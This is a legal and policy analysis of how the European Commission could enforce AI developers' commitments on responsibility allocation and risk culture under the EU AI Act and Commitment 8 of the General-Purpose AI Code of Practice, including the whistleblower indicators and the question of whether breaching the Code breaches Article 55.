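# How the EU can enforce AI developers' commitments on risk culture and responsibility

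## What are the rules, and who enforces them?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its text concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. Chapter V concerns the models underneath those products and places extra duties on the companies that develop the most capable ones. Most of these companies have also signed a voluntary Code of Practice. Alongside many technical promises, the Code commits them to assign responsibility for risk inside the company and to promote a healthy "risk culture". Risk culture is roughly how people in an organisation treat risk in practice, including what leaders signal, what the company rewards, and whether anybody acts when staff raise a concern.

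The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to investigate and fine these companies since 2 August 2026. Whether it could use those powers against a company with a poor risk culture depends on how they interact with the Act and the Code.

### Which companies the rules cover

Chapter V applies to providers of general-purpose AI models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, contains the current definitions. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Typical examples are the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The distinction matters because the Commission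 has different powers over models and over systems.

A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. This applies wherever the provider is based, but a provider outside the EU, such as a Californian company, must appoint a representative in the EU before offering its model there.

The extra duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The European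 Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps), so the duties begin without proof that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of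 scientific experts.

### What those companies must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, unless an exemption for open-source models applies. It must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) adds four more. The provider must:

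- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures;
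- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Article 55 does not use the word "culture", so any argument that it covers culture has to rest on what the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks implies. The duties on evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity each name an activity with a fairly definite product, such as a test result or a secured data centre. Assessing and mitigating systemic risks is a much wider task. It includes the sources of a risk, and Article 55 leaves open what a company has to do to perform it well. One can argue that a company whose managers routinely dismiss warnings from staff is not really assessing its risks, however complete its paperwork.

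Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 lists development among the stages from which systemic risks may stem. One way to reconcile them is that a company answers for risks it built into a model once it releases the model, while a model it never releases stays outside Chapter V. Much of the conduct that reveals a company's risk culture happens before release, so the line between the two provisions could matter a good deal in a real case.

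### The Commission, the AI Office and the national authorities

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid model in which the Member States and the Commission share enforcement of the Act as a whole. For the bans on harmful practices and the transparency rules, for example, national authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems that the EU's own institutions use. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

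By contrast, only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers. Article 88, which activeMind.legal's *Article 88* reproduces in full, gives it "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national market surveillance authority, which checks products in a Member State, may ask the Commission to act where this is necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's own tasks. The authority cannot bring a Chapter V case itself, even if it believes that a model provider is neglecting systemic risk.

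The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate legal entity. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. In practice, AI Office officials read the documents and talk to the companies, and the Commission makes the formal decisions. A fine for a large AI developer would therefore come from the same institution that conducts the EU's trade policy and promotes its technology industry.

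Outside experts support the AI Office. The Scientific Panel, an advisory body of 60 independent AI specialists, recently held its first meeting, and the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate's expertise in the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems clearly qualifies him to judge a model evaluation, but less clearly to judge how a company's managers respond to bad news.

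### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify what an adequate assessment looks like. Codes of practice are supposed to supply that detail, and Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting them drawn up. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, industry, academia and independent experts may support the process. Independent experts led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out on 10 July 2025.

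Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories may use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the Code's three chapters. The Transparency chapter covers model documentation, and the Copyright chapter covers lawful collection of training data and complaints from rights holders. Both are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the most demanding, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework setting out how it manages systemic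 risk, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before releasing a model, it must also submit a Model Report on the model's risks and how it has dealt with them.

Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns risk culture. Its Commitment 8 covers responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation, resources for the people responsible, and risk culture. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories also commit to assigning responsibility within the company, but only for their copyright policy.

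### Dates, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. In between, providers had to comply, but the Commission could neither compel nor fine them. During that time, the AI Office received information and held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and mitigate systemic risk.

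Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The transition applies to individual models, so a provider with one older and one newer model must already meet its duties for the newer one. This is workable for most technical requirements, because the company can test and document each model separately. Risk culture is harder to separate by model, since the same managers, with the same incentives, are usually responsible for both. A provider that has released any model with systemic risk since August 2025 therefore probably gains little from the transition when it comes to risk culture.

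In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Its most prominent change delays the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain tools used in employment or law enforcement, until 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. The delay does not cover the whole Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers still began on 2 August 2026.

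The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the AI Act's dates for general-purpose models, although it amends the two articles that contain the Act's timetable, Articles 111 and 113. It also leaves the four duties in Article 55(1) unchanged. The law firm WSGR advised its clients on 3 August 2026 that the amendments do not affect the start of enforcement.

The Omnibus does make some minor changes that affect Chapter V. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU, but it must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

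The amendments also give the AI Office investigative powers over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine books and data, and ask staff for oral explanations. These powers would be well suited to investigating a company's culture, but the Omnibus does not extend them to the duties of model providers under Chapter V.

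### Four powers, and why culture fits them badly

Against the provider of a general-purpose model, the Commission can do four things:

- It can request documents and information from the provider.
- It can obtain access to the model in order to evaluate it.
- It can require measures, from better risk mitigation up to restricting the model, withdrawing it or recalling it from the market.
- It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

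For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. However, the Commission describes the technical compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and expects, if anything, to intensify them. It reserves its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

These powers are better suited to checking models and documents than to assessing an organisation's risk culture. Officials can test a model for dangerous capabilities and compare a Model Report with the evaluations it cites. But risk culture shows in who gets promoted, whether engineers who report problems get a hearing, and whether the company delays a launch when a safety test is unfinished. Tests on a model reveal little of this directly, and a company can have an excellent policy on speaking up that nobody follows. The remedies have the same weakness, since taking a model off the market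 does not change how its developer makes decisions.

The Act contains few rules on how companies organise themselves internally. In its list of frequently asked questions, the European Commission writes that the Act "does not require any particular internal governance within the company", but adds that providers of high-risk AI systems need a quality management system. This should include an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The EU's legislators put no equivalent duty in Article 55, even though that article governs the most capable models.

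The Commission's answer is general guidance that predates the Omnibus and does not discuss the Code, so it does little to settle whether a culture commitment is enforceable. A provider's lawyers would probably still quote it early in any dispute.

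## What do signatories promise about responsibility and risk culture?

Commitment 8 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter is titled "Systemic risk responsibility allocation". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces the final text in its web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each of the Commitment's three promises has its own Measure. Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, runs to several hundred words and includes suggested job titles. Measure 8.2, on resources, is very short. Measure 8.3, on culture, has one sentence of duties and a list of examples.

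### Measure 8.1: who is responsible for what

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define at least four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** means overseeing the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, running those processes and handling the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping to carry out the processes and keeping watch over them.
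- **Assurance** means giving the board, or another suitable independent body, evidence on whether the processes are adequate.

Assurance is the least familiar of these. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) defines it as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. An internal audit department usually provides it, evaluating the rest of the company independently and reporting directly to the board. An internal auditor would check whether the people who decide if a model is safe to release followed a sound process, but would not make that decision.

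Companies must then allocate the four responsibilities across the levels of their organisation. The Code lists five levels. The highest is the "management body in its supervisory function", the people who oversee the executives, such as an American company's board of directors or a German company's supervisory board. Another suitable independent body can take its place. The other four are the executives, the relevant operational teams, internal assurance providers and external assurance providers, such as third-party auditors. The last two are included only "if available", so the basic duty does not oblige a company to set up an internal audit department. The allocation only has to be "suitable" for the company's governance structure and complexity.

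That would leave companies guessing about what the AI Office will accept, so Measure 8.1 also describes one arrangement that should be good enough. The Measure is "presumed to be fulfilled" if a signatory meets four conditions, one for each responsibility:

- A specific committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees systemic risk. One or more suitable independent bodies may do this instead.
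- The executives who run the activities that create systemic risk, such as the Head of Research or Head of Product, also own the risk. They assign lower-level responsibilities to the managers of particular research areas or products.
- At least one executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, supports and monitors the risk processes, including by conducting risk assessments. This person "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core activities that may produce systemic risk.
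- A relevant party, such as a Chief Audit Executive, provides assurance to the board or independent body, with the support of an internal audit function or equivalent. External assurance is added "as appropriate".

The strictest rule in Commitment 8 is that the monitoring executive must not run research or product. A Head of Product usually has launch dates to meet, which gives them a reason to play down a warning that would delay a launch. Someone without those targets is better placed to take it seriously. The rule is easy to check, because an organisation chart and a few job descriptions will usually show whether one person holds both roles.

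However, it does not regulate the monitoring executive's pay, so a company could satisfy it while tying its Chief Risk Officer's bonus to product revenue. It also does not give this executive a veto over releases, so a company could fully separate the two roles and still overrule its Chief Risk Officer every time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI companies' safety frameworks against a list of offices similar to the Code's. Its criteria include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function involved in AI governance, and a board committee that oversees decisions involving risk.

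Smaller companies get easier conditions. A single board member may take on the oversight, and the board may periodically assess the risk processes itself rather than rely on an audit function. Smaller companies also need at least one executive who supports and monitors the processes, but the text does not repeat the requirement for larger companies that this person stay out of research and product. This makes sense for a start-up with three executives, although such a company would have less separation of roles than a large one even if its model were just as dangerous.

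The four conditions are an optional route to compliance. A signatory whose Head of Research also monitors risk loses the presumption, but does not automatically break its promise. It can still argue that it has defined responsibilities clearly and in a way that suits its structure. A presumption is also normally weaker than a guarantee. If a company had a Chief Risk Officer on paper while the Head of Research wrote all the risk assessments, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt that the company really met the conditions. The presumption clause also contains the qualifier "as appropriate for the systemic risks", so the signatory and the AI Office could disagree about how it applies.

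Measure 1.1 requires each signatory's Framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk under Measure 8.1. The AI Office receives the Framework unredacted, so it can compare that description with the four conditions without asking for anything else.

### Measure 8.2: resources

A risk team cannot do much without staff, money or information. Under Measure 8.2, signatories must ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks, and the allocation "will include" four kinds:

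- human resources;
- financial resources;
- access to information and knowledge;
- computational resources.

The last two reflect how AI companies work. Testing a large model for dangerous capabilities can take a lot of computing power, which the company could otherwise use to train its next model or serve customers. Access to information matters because a risk team that learns about a new model a week before its release has little time to assess it, however large its budget.

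The list ends in "and", so a company has to provide all four kinds of resources and cannot make up for a lack of computing power by hiring more people. But Measure 8.2 gives no amounts, such as a minimum number of staff or a share of the company's computing power, so the word "appropriate" settles only extreme cases. A Chief Risk Officer with no staff and no access to evaluation results would clearly lack appropriate resources, but a team of 30 that says it needs 50 would be much harder to judge.

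Signatories commit to "allocating appropriate resources" under Commitment 8, which makes it unconvincing to read the Measure as requiring only that the board oversee the budget. Under that reading, a board could comply by carefully reviewing an inadequate budget and then approving it, which would not satisfy the Commitment.

### Measure 8.3: two duties on culture

In the operative part of Measure 8.3, signatories commit to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to "take appropriate measures to ensure" that the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1 "take a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk".

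The first duty is broader, since a company's culture involves everyone who works there. However, it only requires signatories to promote a healthy culture, and a company can do that without succeeding. Evidence that staff are afraid to raise concerns would therefore not be quite enough to show that a signatory broke this promise. The Commission would also want to show that the company did little to address that fear, or that its leaders made it worse.

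The second duty covers fewer people than the first but is stricter. It applies only to those with assigned responsibilities, so it excludes an engineer with no formal role in risk management. But if the company follows the arrangement in Measure 8.1, the duty covers the Head of Research, the Head of Product and the managers below them, who are the people most likely to decide whether a release goes ahead. The first duty is only to promote a healthy culture, while the second is to take measures "to ensure" a certain approach. An annual training video might count as promoting a healthy culture, but it would be a weak way to ensure that a Head of Product under pressure to launch takes risks seriously.

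Measure 8.3 does not define "reasoned and balanced". "Reasoned" at least implies that a decision should rest on evidence and arguments that others can examine, so an executive who approves a release without reading the risk assessment has not taken a reasoned approach. "Balanced" is harder to interpret. According to the chapter's recitals, the introductory statements that guide interpretation, all Commitments and Measures should be read in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. "Balanced" therefore more plausibly means that decision-makers should neither ignore inconvenient evidence nor exaggerate it. A company might still claim that it means weighing risks against commercial benefits, in which case a profitable release could justify a good deal of risk.

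"Appropriate measures" is open-ended as well, but the recitals give it some content. According to the first recital in the official text, *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), "appropriate measures" often have to match or exceed the state of the art, except where a simpler method is enough to rule out systemic risk conclusively. Measure 8.3 uses the same phrase. The recital deals mainly with assessing and mitigating risks over a model's lifetime, and may well have been written with technical methods in mind, but nothing in it limits the phrase to technology. The Commission could therefore argue that a signatory should look to well-run companies in other dangerous industries for ways to manage culture, rather than invent something minimal of its own.

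### The seven indicators

After these two duties, Measure 8.3 lists seven "examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture". They vary a lot in how much a company must do to meet them.

The first indicator is setting the tone "from the top", for example when leaders clearly communicate the company's Framework to staff. A chief executive could easily do this in one email. The tone also depends on how leaders behave when safety and speed conflict, which is probably closer to the indicator's purpose but much harder to assess.

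The next item is allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions about systemic risk. "Allowing" is a low standard, which a company could meet by letting anybody object to a release in a meeting, without requiring the decision-maker to answer the objection or write it down.

The indicator on incentives and independence covers setting incentives, and giving enough independence to staff involved in assessing and mitigating systemic risk, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. Paying safety testers a bonus for finishing before the launch date would count against a company. It is less clear whether the indicator also covers the incentives of people outside risk work, because the phrase "of staff involved in systemic risk assessment and mitigation" may limit whose incentives matter, or only whose independence does. The wider reading fits the indicator's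 purpose better, since product managers are more likely than safety testers to take excessive risks. Even on the narrower reading, a Head of Product who owns systemic risk under Measure 8.1 is arguably "involved" in mitigating it.

Two indicators cover how staff raise concerns and how the company responds. The first is that anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so, and understand the Framework. This indicator depends on results, not just on what the company has set up, but the Code does not specify how often to run a survey, who should run it, or what share of positive answers is enough. The second is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on reports appropriately. If a channel receives no reports, there may be no problems, or staff may not trust it.

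The remaining two items concern whistleblowers, people who disclose wrongdoing or danger that they learn about through their work. One is to inform workers of the company's whistleblower protection policy every year and make the policy easy to find, for example on the company's website. This is the most precise item in Measure 8.3, because a company either sent the notice this year or did not. However, the item does not cover the quality of the policy.

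The last indicator is that the signatory does not retaliate against people who give the competent authorities information about systemic risks. Its detailed wording reads more like a legal prohibition than an example of good culture. Retaliation includes termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. The indicator protects "any person" who acquired the information through work for the signatory, so it should cover contractors as well as employees. The person only needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true.

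Even so, the non-retaliation indicator leaves out some important cases. It covers people "publishing or providing information", but then refers to "competent authorities", so it is unclear whether it protects somebody who goes to a newspaper. It also does not mention people who only complain internally. That omission may matter, because many employees will speak to a manager long before they consider speaking to a regulator. If a company dismissed an engineer for telling her manager that a safety test was inadequate, the indicator's plain wording would not cover her. Her dismissal would still be strong evidence under the indicators on challenging decisions and acting on reports.

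Separate EU legislation also protects whistleblowers, and according to the recitals, Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under that legislation. Still, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter cite the lack of appropriate whistleblower protections as an example of a remaining legal gap and recommend a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

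### Why the indicators are not a checklist

Measure 8.3 introduces the seven indicators as "examples" and puts "and/or" before the last one. A company may therefore show a healthy risk culture through some of the indicators, or through evidence that is not on the list. Summaries of the Code sometimes overstate the commitment by treating the indicators as requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, for instance, signatories must ensure a strong risk culture and protections for whistleblowers.

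This makes it harder for the Commission to build a case on a single missing indicator. If a company that signed never surveys its staff, the Commission cannot conclude from this alone that the company broke Measure 8.3. The company could point to its busy reporting channels or to releases it delayed because an engineer objected.

But the same wording leaves companies without a safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that guarantees compliance. Measure 8.1 is "presumed to be fulfilled" if a signatory meets certain conditions, but that presumption covers only Measure 8.1, and Measures 8.2 and 8.3 have no equivalent. A signatory could send the annual whistleblower notice, get favourable survey results and have its chief executive present the Framework to all staff, and the Commission could still argue that its culture is unhealthy because managers who ignore risk get promoted.

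The table grades each element of Commitment 8 from precise to vague. The grades are a matter of judgement. "Promise" means that a signatory commits to the element itself, "route" means that the element is one of the conditions for the presumption, and "example" means that the element is only an indicator.

| Element | Measure | Status | Precision | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who monitors risk does not run research or product | 8.1 | Route | Precise | The executive's pay and power to stop a release |
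| Annual notice of whistleblower policy | 8.3 | Example | Precise | Whether the policy is any good |
| Board committee or independent body oversees risk | 8.1 | Route | Fairly precise | Which independent bodies are "suitable" |
| Executives in charge of research or product own the risk | 8.1 | Route | Fairly precise | How far down the company ownership extends |
| No retaliation | 8.3 | Example | Fairly precise | Disclosures to the public |
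| Assurance for the board or independent body | 8.1 | Route | Partly vague | When external assurance is "appropriate" |
| Four responsibilities, clearly defined | 8.1 | Promise | Partly vague | Which division of roles suits the company |
| Four kinds of resources | 8.2 | Promise | Partly vague | How much of each |
| Favourable anonymous surveys | 8.3 | Example | Partly vague | Frequency, organiser and passing score |
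| Active reporting channels | 8.3 | Example | Partly vague | How much use is enough, and what response |
| Incentives and independence | 8.3 | Example | Vague | Whose incentives, and which risks are "excessive" |
| Challenge of decisions | 8.3 | Example | Vague | Whether anybody must respond |
| Tone from the top | 8.3 | Example | Vague | What counts beyond communicating the Framework |
| "Reasoned and balanced approach" | 8.3 | Promise | Vague | What leaders may weigh against risk |
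| Healthy risk culture | 8.3 | Promise | Very vague | Almost everything |

None of the elements in the top two grades is itself a promise. The Code is much more exact about one acceptable way to organise a company, or possible signs of a healthy culture, than about what signatories must do. A case under Commitment 8 would therefore usually have to connect a specific fact, such as the demotion of a whistleblower, to a general promise, such as promoting a healthy risk culture. Whether a promise this general can support a penalty is a separate legal question.

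### How the wording came about

The experts who drafted the Code worked in four groups, one of which dealt with "governance risk mitigation", or how companies organise themselves to manage risk. Three drafts preceded the final version, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Outsiders sent 427 submissions to the initial consultation, 354 to the survey on the first draft and 336 to the survey on the second, according to the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

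The third draft had 16 Commitments on safety and security, compared with 10 in the final chapter. The draft contained no key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for judging whether a company has kept a promise. The chairs said the final version wouldn't have any either, and that they had sharpened the reporting Commitments instead. This helps explain why Measure 8.3 mentions staff surveys but sets no score for a company to reach.

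Measure 8.3 hardly meets the drafters' own standard. Commitments could be fairly general, but Measures "should be specific", and providers should clearly understand how to meet them. Measure 8.1, with its presumption, is a good example of this. Measure 8.3 describes what the drafters associated with a healthy culture, but not how much a company must do to comply.

Yet the same principle also gives a reason for leaving culture open. The drafters wanted to make Measures robust against circumvention, partly by avoiding unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics". Survey scores are a proxy for culture, which a regulator cannot measure directly. A company that had to reach 80% positive answers could do so by encouraging staff to answer positively, even if its culture stayed the same or got worse. Treating surveys as one example among seven avoids giving companies a number to aim for, but it leaves those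 that want to comply less certain about what is required.

These drafting principles come from the introduction to a draft, so they do not bind anybody. In a dispute, a company could still cite them to argue that the drafters never meant such an unspecific Measure to have serious consequences. The Commission could cite them to reply that the drafters deliberately avoided checklists that a company can satisfy on paper.

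The third draft also required companies to detail "governance risk mitigation measures" in their Frameworks, alongside the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks. The final text drops that general item, and the only governance content it expressly requires is a description of how the company allocates responsibility, so a Framework that omits culture would not obviously be incomplete. The Commission's best counterargument is that the Framework must also describe at a high level the measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk "to adhere to this Chapter", which includes Measure 8.3. That argument works only if promoting a healthy culture counts as a way of assessing or mitigating risk.

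### The October 2026 study

On 28 October 2026, the EU Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret Commitment 8 and, in particular, what providers should prioritise when they implement it. The catalogue lists the author as the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office.

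The paper first gives a legal analysis of the three Measures, then notes how they reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries. It draws on both to recommend implementation priorities for each Measure and provide a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The legal analysis uses the common methods for interpreting EU law. Literal interpretation is based on the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation on the surrounding text and related law, and teleological interpretation on the provision's purpose. The study also considers two general principles of EU law. Proportionality means, roughly, that a burden should not go beyond what its aim requires. *Effet utile* ("useful effect") means preferring a reading that gives a provision practical force over one that leaves it without effect.

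Different methods of interpretation can lead to different results for Measure 8.3. A literal reading favours the company, because "promote" is a weak verb and the indicators are only examples. A systematic reading is more mixed. Measure 8.1 contains a presumption and Measure 8.3 does not, which suggests that the drafters did not want any fixed list of steps to settle whether a culture is healthy. But they also chose not to make the indicators mandatory, as they did with the four kinds of resources in Measure 8.2. Purpose and *effet utile* favour the Commission, because the promise would achieve almost nothing if a company could keep it by publishing a poster about speaking up. Proportionality limits how much the Commission can ask, especially of a small company or one whose models pose less risk.

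On the most plausible reading, a signatory has to make a real effort that fits the risks its models pose, but it can choose how to do so. No court has confirmed this reading.

The study concentrates on Measure 8.1 and covers the other two in less depth, on the grounds that "the need for clarification is greatest" there. Measure 8.1 is already the most detailed of the three, and its details raise questions that lawyers can answer from the text, such as which independent bodies are suitable or what counts as a core business activity. Measure 8.3, on culture, has less text to interpret. As a result, Measure 8.1 now has a checklist as well as a presumption, while signatories have neither for Measure 8.3.

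The study almost certainly does not bind the Commission, because EU institutions impose binding rules through legal acts such as regulations and decisions. A provider could argue that a study from the AI Office's directorate-general counts as guidance under the recital that asks for the chapter to be interpreted in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". That argument is weak unless the AI Office adopts the study's conclusions. Still, the Commission would find it awkward to pursue a company over Measure 8.1 if the company had followed every item on a checklist that the Commission's own department published.

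## Does breaking a promise in the Code break the law?

Breaking a promise in the Code does not automatically break the law. Article 101(1)(a) of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider for infringing "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", and the Code is not part of the Regulation. To fine a signatory for breaking Measure 8.3, on risk culture, the Commission would have to show that the same conduct infringes a provision of the Act, most obviously the duty in Article 55(1) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Whether it can do this depends on the legal effect of signing the Code and on how far Article 55 can be read to cover internal governance.

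### What a company gains by signing

Article 55(2), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, gives providers of models with systemic risk three ways to show that they meet their duties. They can rely on a code of practice, comply with a European harmonised standard, or show "alternative adequate means of compliance". A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Complying with one gives the provider a "presumption of conformity" for the duties that the standard covers. Providers can rely on a code only until such a standard exists.

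Article 53(4) contains the same rule for the basic duties of all model providers. There seems to be no harmonised standard for either set of duties yet, so providers choose between the Code and other means of compliance.

The Code gives a company less protection than a standard would. According to its introductory text, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The European Parliament and Council confirmed this in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, where they describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity.

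This limits the value of the presumption in Measure 8.1. Even if a company meets all the conditions for it, the Commission could still argue that the company is not properly assessing its risks under Article 55.

The same logic also helps companies. If keeping a promise in the Code does not prove compliance, it is hard to see why breaking one should prove an infringement.

Signing the Code also differs from signing a contract. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code calls for the signature of someone with authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive, but it also allows signatories to withdraw at any time. Withdrawing would do little to protect a company under investigation, because Article 55(1) applies whether or not the company is a signatory, and the Commission could still examine what it did while it was one.

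When EU legislators want to make a company's commitments enforceable, they say so explicitly in the law. Under the Omnibus, a company under investigation by the AI Office over an AI system can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding by decision. Breaking a binding commitment is then a ground for a fine, separate from infringing the Act. Model providers can also offer binding commitments, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares that procedure to the settlement of competition cases. But making those commitments binding also requires a Commission decision, and signing the Code does not involve one. A company's lawyers could reasonably argue that the legislators deliberately left breaches of the Code off the list of punishable conduct.

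### What the Commission has decided about the Code

Signatories can rely on the Code only because the Commission and the AI Board, a body of Member State representatives, have assessed it as adequate. The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties of model providers began to apply. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission found that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The Board issued a separate assessment. The Code remains subject to monitoring and possible adaptation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

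These assessments concern the text of the Code, not the conduct of any company. If the Code is adequate, a company that follows all of it is probably doing enough to comply with Article 55, but this does not show that a company must do everything in the Code to comply. A small developer might manage its risks well without an anonymous staff survey or a formal reporting channel, and the assessments do not rule this out.

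Still, they give the Commission some help. The Commission accepted the whole Safety and Security chapter, including Measure 8.3, as a way to meet Article 55, which suggests that it sees risk culture as relevant to that article. The company's best reply is that, under Article 56, codes are meant to cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code may therefore contain more than the Act requires, and the company would say the promise about culture is one of these additions.

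Until July 2026, it was also debatable whether the adequacy assessments were enough to give the Code any legal effect. Article 55(2) refers to an "approved" code of practice. Under Article 56(6) as it then stood, the AI Office and the Board had to assess whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could separately "approve" it through an implementing act, a type of binding decision adopted under the supervision of the Member States. The Article used the word "approve" only for the second procedure. A company could therefore have argued that there was no approved code, although the Commission considered an adequacy assessment sufficient.

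The Omnibus has largely settled this by abolishing the second procedure. Its recitals add that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns representatives in the EU, but it presumably means Article 55(2).)

The Commission appears never to have used the abolished procedure to give the Code "general validity", a term the Act did not explain. On the broadest interpretation, general validity would have made the Code the only acceptable way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. Every provider of a model with systemic risk would then have had to meet Commitment 8, and the distinction between the Code and the law would have mattered much less.

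The Commission still has one way to impose detailed rules on everybody. If it finds a code inadequate, Article 56(9) allows it to set common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 through an implementing act. However, it would first have to reverse its own assessment of the Code, and it has shown no sign of wanting to.

### From Measure 8.3 to Article 55

To fine a company over its risk culture, the Commission therefore has to argue that a breach of Measure 8.3 is also a breach of Article 55(1). The best textual support is *Recital 114* of the AI Act, which states that providers of models with systemic risk should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", for example through "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes".

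This recital makes it difficult to argue that Article 55 is only about testing models, because it presents governance as one way a company assesses and mitigates risk. The word "continuously" supports the same reading. A company can run a single test without much organisation, but it cannot track its risks for years unless somebody is responsible for doing so. The recital also weakens the Commission's general statement that the Act does not require any particular internal governance. The two are compatible if Article 55 requires some governance but leaves the form to the company.

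But the recital has limits. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendments, explains the usual rule that recitals do not bind on their own, although authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. The recital also mentions governance processes only as an example of risk-management policies, which are themselves an example of how to assess and mitigate risk. A company could accept every word of the recital and say that it chose other methods.

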